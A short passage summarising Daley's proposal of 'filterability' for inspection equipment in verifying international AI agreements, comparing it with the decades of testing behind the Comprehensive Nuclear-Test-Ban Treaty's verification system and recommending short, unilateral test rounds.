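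Daley proposes to slow the cycle with a requirement called filterability, under which inspection equipment must separate the answer about compliance from everything else and the inspected party must be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers this approach unproven against a hostile state. The two sides could start testing it before they agreed on any limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for that timetable and recommends short rounds of tests, which each country could begin on its own.
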